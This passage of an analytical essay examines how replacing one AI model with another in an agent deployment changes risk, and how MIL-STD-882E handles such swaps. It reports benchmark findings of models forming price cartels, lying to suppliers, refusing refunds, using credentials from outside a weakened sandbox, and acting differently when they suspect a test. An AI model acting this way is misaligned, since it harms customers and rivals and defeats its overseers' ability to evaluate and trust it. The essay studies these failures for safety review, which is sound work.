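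Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. So they were still supervising, but more by stepping in during the work and less by approving actions in advance. A single number like E cannot represent that shift. Whether interrupting protects as well as approving in advance depends on the hazard. Interrupting works for a long job that is going wrong, but it would have been too late for PocketOS, whose database the agent deleted with one command. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, suggests that those who watch the agent and interrupt it review approval requests less closely. Only 20 percent of the developers in the study logged or audited what their agents did.

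The smooth rise is evidence against an immediate jump, but it doesn't rule out a slower response to better models. Turn length is a rough measure, because a faster model shortens turns while harder tasks lengthen them. The longest turns also declined after mid-January, as the number of users doubled, and rebounded with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Inside Anthropic, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is consistent with the theory, but people also have fewer reasons to intervene when the model is better.

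Trust may also carry over from one model to the next. Someone who turned on automatic approval with an old model will probably leave it on after an upgrade. In the worked example, the upgrade would first move the agent to the middle column of the table, and only later towards the last one. An engineer who measured how much people checked in the week of the upgrade would miss the later move.

How much people delegate depends on the person as well as the model. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude took about 12 actions for each prompt from an expert, compared with five for a novice. The difference remained after the analysts controlled for the model family and the kind of work. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions on what to do, but only 20 percent of those on how to do it.

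### How much checking was there to lose?

Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates as one measure of real authority. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives such a count, with users approving 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, and users did reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval.

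Anthropic therefore commissioned a more direct test, in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers might have taken more care on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for an automatic alternative. But a separate randomised study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), found that people approved 40 to 67 percent of the overreaching actions that prompts showed them, depending on the permission system.

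The decline within a session points to fatigue rather than to a better model. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness and delivery pressure instead of a considered preference. An upgrade can also do less damage to checking when people already stop few dangerous commands. If a person stops only 14 percent of them, ending the checks entirely raises the share that gets through from 86 to 100 percent. If the person stops 95 percent, the share rises from 5 to 100 percent.

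In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most of these prompts with an automatic check. The check had blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands, and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer. Fatigue and growing trust in the model don't affect this kind of check, but a model swap can still weaken it.

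## What happens when different models run in the same scaffold?

The most direct way to measure the effect of an upgrade is to change the model while keeping the agent's scaffold, tools and permissions fixed, then compare the results. These experiments usually count outcomes such as profits or rule violations. More violations can mean that the new model is more capable or that it behaves worse. Either change can add to risk, but only greater capability adds to effective authority.

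### A year of running a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, every model runs the same simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. Each model starts with $500, finds suppliers on the internet, orders goods by e-mail, stocks the machine from storage and sets the prices. The only measure of success given in its instructions is its bank balance at the end of the year. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can undercut one another, trade and exchange e-mails.

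The table gives average balances over five or six runs of the single-player version, and the conduct that Andon Labs reported from both versions. The newest results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Balance after a year | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Price cartels and deception |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Price cartels and deception |
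| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below Opus 4.7 | Fewer price cartels, no deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Price cartels, lies to suppliers |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Price cartels in all six Arena games, lies to suppliers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | No cartels, but lies to suppliers and refuses refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Honest with suppliers, turned down cartels in five Arena games |
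| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | No cartels, but lies to suppliers and keeps goods it never paid for |

The balance is indirect evidence about authority, since it measures how much a model can achieve with a fixed set of tools and permissions over thousands of steps, not its control over a hazard. By this measure, ability mostly rose. GPT-6 Astra finished with about twice as much as GPT-5.5, and xAI's Grok 4.7 finished with $10,537, compared with $35 for Grok 4.3.

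Scores for Anthropic's models rose and fell from one release to the next, and an operator who always switched to the newest Opus would have made less money after two of the upgrades in the table. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, but Andon Labs gives error margins of $2,094 and $1,181 for the two, so the test doesn't show which is better. Andon Labs also fits a trend line that rises by $822 a month, but only through the record-setting models, whose scores can only go up.

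Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. If so, the existing permissions allow much higher earnings than any model has achieved yet.

The fall from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 surprised Andon Labs, whose *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the newer model sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its machine mostly empty. Petersson (2026), the company's co-founder, offers one explanation in his talk *Vending-Bench*. He says the Opus 4.8 system card stated that Anthropic had dropped a part of its training meant to teach business skills.

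The scaffold may also have suited the new model less well. At its maximum reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that this filled the model's context (the text it can take into account at once), so it had to condense its history more than twice as often and forgot more. Opus 4.8 did much better at a lower reasoning setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. A low score in an unchanged scaffold can therefore understate what a model could do with one setting changed.

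### Price cartels and lies

The models' conduct did not track their ability. The practices of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview included forming price cartels, falsely claiming to have paid refunds and using their hold over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Andon Labs found only price-fixing in Opus 4.8, and less of it. When Opus 4.8 did turn down a cartel, the reason seemed to be the risk of consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. Opus 4.8's restraint might therefore not hold where it expected no punishment.

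Claude Fable 5, released less than two weeks later, reversed part of the improvement. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, and GPT-5.5 never accepted one. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

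The gap is large, but it comes from few runs. If the two models were equally prone to cartels, a difference at least this big would turn up about one time in ten (by Fisher's exact test, two-sided). Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many e-mails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. But even after adjusting for the number of e-mails, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 wrote to coordinate prices at more than twice the rate of Opus 4.8.

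Fable 5 did not benefit from this, finishing behind both rivals in the Arena and behind Opus 4.7 in the single-player version at every reasoning setting. The comparison therefore shows a change in what the model attempts, but no sign that it is better at this business.

Some other Arena results do bear on authority. TechFeed, a Japanese site, reports that Opus 5 started a wholesale business without being told to and offered rivals bulk discounts if they matched its retail prices. The tools let an agent send e-mails, buy stock and set its own prices, but Opus 5 could also use them to put pressure on its rivals' prices.

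Nothing outside the models stopped them. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the Opus 5 games, describes an address where agents could report problems to their "management". Management always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act, but it never intervened. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for no less than $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

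A different test of the same model had given a more favourable result. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had reported days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, and a better overall score for misaligned behaviour than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5. Both results can be right, because Anthropic used its standard audit scenarios and Andon Labs put the model in a long competition for money. An operator who relied on the audit alone could have expected an upgrade to Opus 5 to reduce deception in a job like the Andon Labs competition.

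Opus 5.5 changed the picture again. Andon Labs counted about thirty occasions on which it considered collusion and rejected it, and none on which it took part. But it still lied to suppliers. In one run it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. (Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it invented the number.)

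The Arena is a less controlled comparison than the single-player version, because an agent's rivals are part of its environment. Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed a cartel, and Kimi K3. Opus 5.5 played four games against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, neither of which colluded. Some of the improvement between the two Opus models may have come from playing against better-behaved rivals.

Switching between OpenAI's models to save money could change an agent's conduct. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which makes 93 percent as much money, so many operators would switch. Yet Astra never lied in these tests, while GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. An operator who watched only the balance would notice a large saving and a small loss of income, but could miss any lying.

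### A sandbox with deliberate weaknesses

Anthropic has compared its models in a setting closer to the access incidents of 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

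Mythos 5.2 crossed the boundary about a thirteenth as often as Mythos 5. The most likely reason is that it behaves better, rather than that it is less capable, since it is also better at finding software bugs. That would be a real reduction in risk for an operator.

A low count of sandbox escapes is very weak evidence about a model's effective authority, because a model that could leave but doesn't produces the same count as one that can't. To estimate authority, an evaluator would have to instruct the model to try to leave and record how often it succeeds.

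The figure is also limited as evidence about risk. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Replacing a model with a weaker one

Operators also switch to smaller models, usually to save money, which can create a different danger. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) tested agents that did errands in a set of simulated apps and kept notes with login details. In the hazardous tasks, the note for the relevant app held another user's working credentials, which the agent never needed. A program recorded harm whenever the agent used that person's access or changed their account.

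The scaffold contained four written safeguards: a label on each note identifying its owner, and instructions for the agent to compare any credential in a note with the user's own, to check the account after logging in, and never to act for anyone else. So and colleagues measured harm under all 16 combinations of these safeguards, from none to all four, and called a combination protected if harm occurred in at most 5 percent of runs.

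They then defined a measure of how much protection remains. The margin of a protected scaffold is the smallest number of safeguards whose removal would push harm above 5 percent:

m(T) = min { |T \ T′| : T′ ⊆ T, h(T′) > 0.05 }.

Here T is the set of safeguards in place, T′ is the set left after some are removed, and h is the harm rate. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the study's main model, either the owner label or the credential check was enough by itself to keep the harm rate low, and the other two instructions were not. The full set therefore had a margin of 2. Removing the label left the harm rate low but cut the margin to 1, because the credential check was the only sufficient safeguard left.

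So and colleagues used this to study agents that rewrite their own scaffolds. In most of their runs, a program proposed deleting one safeguard at a time, and an acceptance rule used test results to decide whether to keep the shorter scaffold. One run accepted three deletions in a row. With DeepSeek, harm rose only from 0 to 0.025. When the researchers put the weaker Qwen3-30B into the same scaffold, the agent misused credentials in 0.575 of runs, compared with at most 0.05 for two stronger models.

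Qwen3-30B, the weaker model, depended on different safeguards than DeepSeek. It misused credentials in 2 of 200 runs when the scaffold had the owner label and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 with only the label, and in 89 of 200 without the label. DeepSeek did not need the label as long as the credential check remained.

More testing with the original model did not solve this. The next table compares four acceptance rules, with six runs for each.

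| Condition for accepting a deletion | Runs that ended unprotected with DeepSeek | Average final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent solves more tasks | 5 | 0.33 | 48% |
| It also passes 120 tests for harm | 0 | 1.17 | 21% |
| It solves more tasks and stays protected if any one remaining safeguard fails | 0 | 1.33 | 4% |
| The gain in solved tasks is statistically significant | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

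With the 120 tests, every scaffold stayed safe when it ran DeepSeek, but with Qwen3-30B the agent still misused credentials in about a fifth of runs. Testing what happens when one safeguard fails protected much better. The strict statistical rule did best here, mainly because it accepted hardly any deletions. In a second environment, where a safeguard hindered the agent, deleting that safeguard produced a real gain, and the same rule often accepted the deletion.

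Comparing the safety text would not always have revealed the problem either. In another test, So and colleagues ran GEPA, an existing program that automatically improves an agent's instructions, three times. All three final scaffolds kept the credential rules word for word, and none caused harm with DeepSeek. But in two of them, GEPA had rewritten the template for notes to include an instruction to log in with the stored credentials. With Qwen3-30B, those two scaffolds led to misuse in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none in 80 with the original scaffold.

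This experiment is about risk rather than authority. All the models could use someone else's credential, which takes a login and one further call, so swapping the model mainly changed how often this happened. The four safeguards worked only if the model followed them, so none was independent of the model.

A model too weak for the job can still do harm. Qwen3-30B solved only about 5 percent of the ordinary tasks and ran out of steps in most of its runs, but it often misused credentials. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from the current generation, followed none of the four safeguards reliably.

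The study doesn't show how common such failures are. So and colleagues introduced most of the deletions themselves, in two simulated environments, and the largest effects came from much weaker models. In three other tests, strong models avoided the harms on their own. The results are fairly reassuring for an ordinary upgrade, since the stronger models did almost as well with the thinned-out scaffolds as with the better-protected ones.

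### One request, four models

Different models rarely face exactly the same decision in a real job. Andon Labs approximated this by replaying a decision from a radio station run by a Gemini model. In June 2026 the agent played a listener's request for "Erika", a marching song of the Wehrmacht, and later apologised on air. Petersson says the company copied the station's environment, including the agent's real history, and replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90 percent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it.

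Playing a song takes one command, so all four models had the same effective authority over this outcome, and their results differed only because they behaved differently. 25 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 11 percent, which would be far too high for a serious hazard.

A model swap in a live business gave a much less clear result. Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm with Gemini 3.1 Pro as its manager and later replaced it with GPT-5.5. Petersson's slides show a loss of nearly $6,000 under Gemini, before fixed costs, and a modest improvement after the change. But Gemini managed the opening weeks, when newspaper coverage brought unusual demand, and GPT-5.5 took over when the café was quieter. The models also failed in different ways. Gemini accepted a customer's claim to a 99 percent discount, while GPT-5.5 was harder to fool but turned away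 an influencer whose offer of publicity might have been worth a free item.

### When the model recognises the test

Models often notice that they are in a simulation, and this can make them behave worse or better than they would in real use. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were only part of the simulation, so it might treat real customers better. Another model might behave well in a test because it expects someone to check. An evaluator who doesn't know which applies can't treat the rate of misconduct in a simulation as an upper or lower limit on the rate in real use.

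Test awareness can also hide ability. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' results, Claude Fable 5.2 finished 12th on Vending-Bench 2. It recognised the benchmark and recalled details from the paper about it, such as how the simulation sets demand for each product. When a supplier closed, it assumed the test's designers had set a trap. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its low balance is poor evidence that it would manage a real business worse than the eleven models above it.

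Evidence about what a model can do is still somewhat more reliable than evidence about how it will behave. If a model completes a long sequence of steps in a simulation, it can do so at least under those conditions, whatever it believed at the time. A failure shows much less, because the model may have held back or the scaffold may have suited it badly. Simulations are therefore better at showing that an upgrade has added authority than at ruling it out.

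Success in a simulation may not carry over to the real world, though. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents devise and start real businesses. One business made four sales and lost $177, and another made two and lost $503, whereas the vending simulation produced five-figure balances. Real customers and suppliers may stop an agent in ways that no simulation includes.

Copying a real environment, as Andon Labs did with the radio station, is a partial remedy for agents suspecting that they are in a simulation. Petersson reports that agents with a real history show far fewer signs of this suspicion, especially in the first few turns. The method therefore suits single decisions, such as the song request, better than hazards that take dozens of steps.

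## Would a model swap trigger a review under MIL-STD-882E?

The experiments with fixed scaffolds show that a swap can change what an agent achieves and how it behaves. A US defence program is likely to look for such changes only if its rules call for a new safety review. The main rules are in MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's standard for identifying hazards in its systems and managing their risks, from design to disposal. Its text supports a review after a model swap, but the review depends on someone telling the safety staff about the swap.

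The standard binds a contractor through a contract. If the contract cites the standard without naming any specific tasks, only the definitions and general requirements (Sections 3 and 4) are mandatory. Each of the standard's optional tasks becomes mandatory only if the contract names it.

A language model fits the standard's definition of software, a combination of computer instructions and computer data that lets a computer perform "computational or control functions". The definition covers commercial products, and a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are computer data. A model hosted on a provider's servers is a less obvious case because the program never holds a copy. But the standard's definition of a system includes services, so it would be hard to argue that a hosted model is not part of the system it controls.

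### Accepting a risk for one configuration

Under paragraph 4.3.7, an official with the right authority must accept each known risk before the system exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. If the risk is High or Serious, the top two of four levels, a representative of the users must formally agree before the official accepts it. For the life of the system, the government keeps its record of the configuration that supported the decision.

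At the depot, then, an official accepted the overfill risk for a configuration that contained Model A. The paragraph doesn't require a new acceptance just because Model B replaces Model A. It requires one when mishap reports, user feedback, experience with similar systems or other sources reveal a new hazard, or show that a known risk is higher or lower than people had thought.

### Changes after a system enters service

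Paragraph 4.3.8 comes closer to covering a swap. Once a system is in service, the program office must keep looking for hazards, taking into account "any changes", including those to software, hardware, interfaces, users and missions. It must also have procedures that make its risk staff aware of these changes, for example by including them in configuration control, the process by which a program approves and records changes to a system.

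A model swap is a software change, so the program office has to consider it. The office decides how thoroughly, since the paragraph doesn't prescribe any particular test or analysis. The paragraph requires formal acceptance only for a new hazard or a known hazard whose risk level has risen.

"Risk level" is a coarse measure because the standard has only four levels, each covering several combinations of severity and probability. An appendix gives example numbers for the probability bands, with "Remote" ranging from one in a million to one in a thousand. The next table applies those bands to the depot's invented figures, assuming that every overfill leads to a fatal fire and that the program counts fires per task.

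| | Old model | New model, first estimate | New model, less favourable estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous transfers begun | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 1 in 100,000 tasks | 1 in 10,000 tasks |
| Share that end in an overfill | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Overfills | 1 in 100,000 tasks | 1 in 200,000 tasks | 1 in 20,000 tasks |
| Probability level | Remote | Remote | Remote |
| Risk level | Serious | Serious | Serious |

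The risk in the last column is five times the risk with the old model, but the risk level is the same. Overfills would have to become a hundred times as frequent before the level rose to High. Counting over a longer period of 2,000 tasks wouldn't reveal the increase either, because all three columns would then be High, the top level.

Paragraph 4.3.7 is stricter here because it refers to a higher or lower risk rather than a higher level, so a fivefold increase would need a new acceptance. But somebody has to discover the increase first. At one overfill in 20,000 tasks, a depot that performs 2,000 tasks a year would have one every ten years on average.

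A program can agree on finer bands, and the standard's separate grade for software control could change even when the risk level doesn't.

### Engineering changes and the control board

Task 304 gives the contractor a more specific duty for every engineering change proposal (a formal request to alter a system's approved design) and every change notice, whether temporary or permanent. The contractor must identify hazards that the change might create or modify, assess the risks and record the results. The contractor must also ask whether the change offers a chance to remove a hazard or reduce its risk, which could lead someone at the depot to limit the total volume the agent may move without confirmation.

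Task 304 is binding only if the contract names it, although the standard's guidance rates it as generally applicable from engineering development through operation. The review it requires is also triggered only by a filed document. If a contractor regards the new model as an interchangeable part with the same interface and files neither a proposal nor a notice, the task does not require a review. Paragraph 4.3.8 still applies, but the program office has to find out about the swap on its own.

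The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide for defence customers and their software developers, gives more detailed advice. Under its Process Task 13, the configuration control board, which approves changes, includes a system safety member with signature authority over change proposals and upgrades. Software safety staff must review every software change request and advise that member. The guide lists two expected types of change, defect corrections and upgrades that make a system more effective, and a more capable model is an upgrade of this kind.

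The steps that follow would look like this at the depot:

| Step in the guide | At the depot |
|---|---|
| Assess the proposed change | The board receives a request to replace Model A with Model B |
| Compare it with documented hazards and accepted risks | Safety staff reopen the overfill record |
| Look for new hazards, failure modes or causes | They ask whether Model B could cause an overfill in a new way |
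| Mitigate what they find, then analyse and test the modified software | They might limit unconfirmed transfers per shift and repeat the tests |
| Document the risk and obtain acceptance | The responsible official accepts the new or updated risk |
| Update the safety records | The row on the software's control over the hazard changes |

The guide also requires staff to assess what they learn from operating the system, so an operator's remark that confirmation requests had stopped arriving could start a review even without a change request. But its list of analyses that a contract should require leaves out Task 304. If a customer copied only that list, the contract would require a thorough analysis of the original system but would not require Task 304 for later changes.

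A reported swap can still pass without much scrutiny. The request for Model B would list the same tools, permissions, interfaces and hazards as before, so a reviewer who compared the documents might reasonably find no new cause of an overfill. Some tests would also miss the change. If the test is a single request to transfer 60 cubic metres, followed by a check that the operator has to confirm it, both models will pass because the rule still works. The reviewer would see the change in a test where the agent is told to move 400 cubic metres and is expected to trigger a confirmation request, because Model B would fail it.

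### How a swap can go unreported

All of these rules depend on someone knowing that the model has changed. How the depot's software refers to the model largely determines whether anyone there will know.

| Arrangement | How the model changes | The depot's configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | The operator enters a new name | Changes |
| Alias | The provider points the name at another model | Stays the same |
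| Automatic upgrade | The cloud service replaces the model on its own schedule | Stays the same |
| Routing | A program picks a model for each request | Stays the same |
| Retirement of a pinned version | The provider withdraws the model, and the operator must choose another | Changes, under a deadline |

Pinning the system to a dated model version is the easiest arrangement to review, because someone has to edit a file to change the model and configuration control can catch the edit. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both offered dated model names, alongside aliases that could move to a newer version. In October 2024, OpenAI moved the alias "gpt-4o" from a version released in May to one released in August, so customers who used the alias got the newer model without editing anything.

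In 2025, Anthropic's aliases switched only between dated versions of the same model, so they would not have moved a customer to a new generation. Google's "latest" aliases could switch to a new release of a whole model line, with two weeks' notice by e-mail. That is enough time to begin a review if the person who receives the e-mail knows that a safety assessment depends on the model.

On Microsoft's Azure, each deployment had a setting for model upgrades. A customer could have the service upgrade the deployment when a new default version appeared, upgrade it only when the current version expired, or never upgrade it. Never upgrading is the safest setting for configuration control, but the deployment stopped working once Microsoft retired the version, which could leave the depot without an agent that day.

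Azure also offered a router that chose a model for each request, and automatic updates could change the set of models it chose from. Even if that set stays fixed, the old and new models might both be in use on the same day, with the harder orders going to the more capable one. An assessment would then have to cover every model the router could select, and engineers could not assume that an average over all requests described the hazardous ones.

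Even a careful operator has to change models when the vendor retires the one in use. Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and requests to the model would fail after it was retired. The program would then know about the swap, but it couldn't refuse it and keep the old model. If the review isn't finished by the retirement date, the depot must either run an unreviewed model or move fuel without the agent.

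These arrangements matter more for systems that call a commercial service than for a model on an isolated military network, which changes only when somebody installs a new copy. Providers often revise their terms, so a program that relies on a notice period would do well to put it in the contract. Paragraph 4.3.1 supports this by requiring programs to pass applicable requirements down to vendors and suppliers.

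### Evidence of change behind a fixed name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gave early evidence that a model's behaviour can change considerably while its name stays the same. On the same questions, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 percent in the March 2023 version to 51 percent in the June version, while GPT-3.5's improved. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing also dropped sharply, largely because the June version put formatting marks around it.

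The formatting result shows how a small change in a model can break a scaffold that needs its output in a certain form. It doesn't show that the June version was worse at programming. In the paper's first release, every number in the prime-number test was prime, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that a model could score well or badly by usually giving the same answer. Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added composite numbers. Their results are strong evidence that the model's behaviour changed, but weaker evidence that its ability did.

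On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more likely to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It said afterwards that it had not announced the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. An operator who relied on the provider to announce important changes would have had no advance notice of this one.

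Pinning the model version doesn't prevent every unnoticed change. In August and September 2025, errors in Anthropic's serving systems lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers. One error sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts, and in the worst hour it affected 16 percent of that model's requests. The model's name and version were correct throughout. The errors gave the model no new abilities, so they are evidence of unnoticed change but not of growing authority.

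A program that uses an alias with no alert for changes has arguably failed to meet paragraph 4.3.8 before any swap takes place, because it has no procedure for telling its risk staff about one. Many services return the exact name of the model with each answer, so an easy partial remedy is for the scaffold to compare that name with the approved one and stop if they differ. This wouldn't detect an unannounced change under the same exact name. To detect that, the program would need to repeat a fixed set of tests at intervals.

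### The 30-day target

US defence policy now favours frequent model swaps. In a memorandum dated 9 January 2026, the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told its Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a delivery schedule with vendors that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public ..." (Department of War, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*). The memorandum also makes this a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases.

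The memorandum requires the department to be able to deploy a model within 30 days, but it doesn't require every program to do so. Not every deployment involves a hazard as the standard defines it, either. One of the memorandum's projects gives AI models to three million civilian and military staff, many of whom will use them for office work. Another develops agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where an unreviewed swap could matter a great deal.

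Neither MIL-STD-882E nor the Joint Services guide sets a time limit for a review, so the 30-day target doesn't formally contradict them. Whether a review can be finished in 30 days depends on the system. The depot's staff could probably run a few hundred simulated transfers in a week. But the request also has to reach the board, the analysts have to look for new causes of each hazard, and an official has to accept any revised risk, with the users' agreement if it is Serious or High. If the board meets once a month, waiting for a meeting could take up most of the 30 days.

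The reviews would also be frequent. Anthropic released at least five versions of Claude Opus in 2026, from 4.6 to 5.5, and a program that adopted all of them would have to go through these steps at least five times that year. The memorandum calls for designs that allow "component replacement at commercial velocity". Such designs let a program change the model without touching the rest of the system, and that kind of change looks small in a configuration record.

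Pressure on the review process itself may matter more than the deadline. The memorandum takes the general position that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must remove obstacles to rapid fielding, and it sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. It doesn't mention system safety or MIL-STD-882E, but the standard is a departmental document, not a statute, so the board could probably waive parts of it unless a law required them.

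Moving quickly is reasonable if a program knows that the new model reduces the risk in its particular system, since a long review keeps the worse model in service. A newer model may make fewer mistakes, as the depot's did on the first estimate, but the program would need the review to find out whether it reduces that risk.

Approval of a new product can take longer than 30 days. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its approved tools for unclassified work on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing. Because this was a first approval, and security testing checks for different things than a hazard review, it gives little evidence of how quickly the department could replace the model inside a product it had already approved.

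### Has a new edition replaced MIL-STD-882E?

The current version of the standard appears to be the 2012 MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, which a commercial catalogue entry for the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists as active and most current. A safety publication dated 1 May (Department of the Air Force, 2026) still refers to MIL-STD-882E, and the Department of Defense does not appear to have issued MIL-STD-882F.

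Change 1 left the rules on model swaps essentially as they were. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, the amendment mainly added considerations of civilian harm, and also updated references and clarified wording. Her list of revisions includes nothing on AI and no new duty to reassess a system after a change.

A draft of the standard's next edition has existed since January 2021. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, quotes the draft's cover letter, which called the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking". According to the letter, this was because software hazard analysis had for years rested on "the premise of deterministic software", which always gives the same output for the same input. Changes to such software are also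 easier to review, since an engineer can compare two versions line by line and work out what the difference does. An engineer who compares two sets of model weights this way learns almost nothing about how an agent will behave.

The draft included AI in its process for assuring software safety and defined some AI safety tasks for contractors. It also had a planned but unfinished AI criticality index, a counterpart to the existing index that sets how much analysis and testing a software function needs. Green lists other possible additions, including a plan for managing safety data and a handbook on machine learning. None of the items he names deals specifically with replacing one model with another, though the tasks he mentions only in general terms might cover it.

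Progress since then has been slow. In February 2021 the department decided to set up a joint working group, which first had to consider whether a standard from outside government could be used instead. According to Hales, the group identified 31 candidates, found only one that looked viable, and rejected it in December 2022. A technical team then searched MIL-STD-882E for gaps. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that the team found 62. They also report that the Air Force would prepare 882F, in increments, only if the working group recommended a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approved it. Cancelling the standard was still an option.

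Programs can close much of the gap without a new edition of the standard. A contract can name Task 304 and define any change of model as a change notice, including one behind an alias or a router. The depot's contractor would then have to apply the safety process to Model B even though nothing else in the configuration had changed.

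## Would a re-assessment change the software's control category?

A review of the depot's new model could leave the old record unchanged if the reviewers decide that the agent has no more control over the hazard than before. MIL-STD-882E has separate tables for grading that control because its ordinary risk matrix needs a probability. According to paragraph 4.4, the failure probability of a single software function is difficult to determine and can't come from historical data. The Department of Defense therefore requires engineers to grade software by the severity of the possible mishap and how much control the software has over the hardware.

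The definitions don't settle whether a model swap can change this grade, but the text better supports the view that it can. On that reading, the swap at the depot would bring a stricter grade and a requirement to analyse the new model's code, and nobody knows how to do that analysis, in the usual sense, for a language model.

### The five categories and the work they require

Table IV of the standard defines five software control categories. Engineers assign a category to each function, not to the whole system, so one agent can have several. The depot examples here are invented.

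| Category | Software's control | Example at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | It controls hardware, and no planned safeguard could detect a problem and step in | The agent moves fuel with no operator and no working switch |
| 2, Semi-autonomous | It controls hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to detect a problem and step in | The agent moves fuel, and the high-level switch can stop the pump |
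| 3, Redundant fault tolerant | It issues commands that a person or another control entity must complete, with several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | The agent requests a transfer, the operator confirms it, and the switch is a backup |
| 4, Influential | It supplies safety-related information for decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid a mishap | The agent summarises tank levels for the planning staff |
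| 5, No safety impact | It has no such control and supplies no safety-significant information | The agent orders stationery |

(Categories 2 and 3 also cover some software that only supplies information, such as a display that calls for immediate action by an operator.)

Table V combines the category with the severity of the mishap to give the software criticality index. A lower number means more critical software.

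| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
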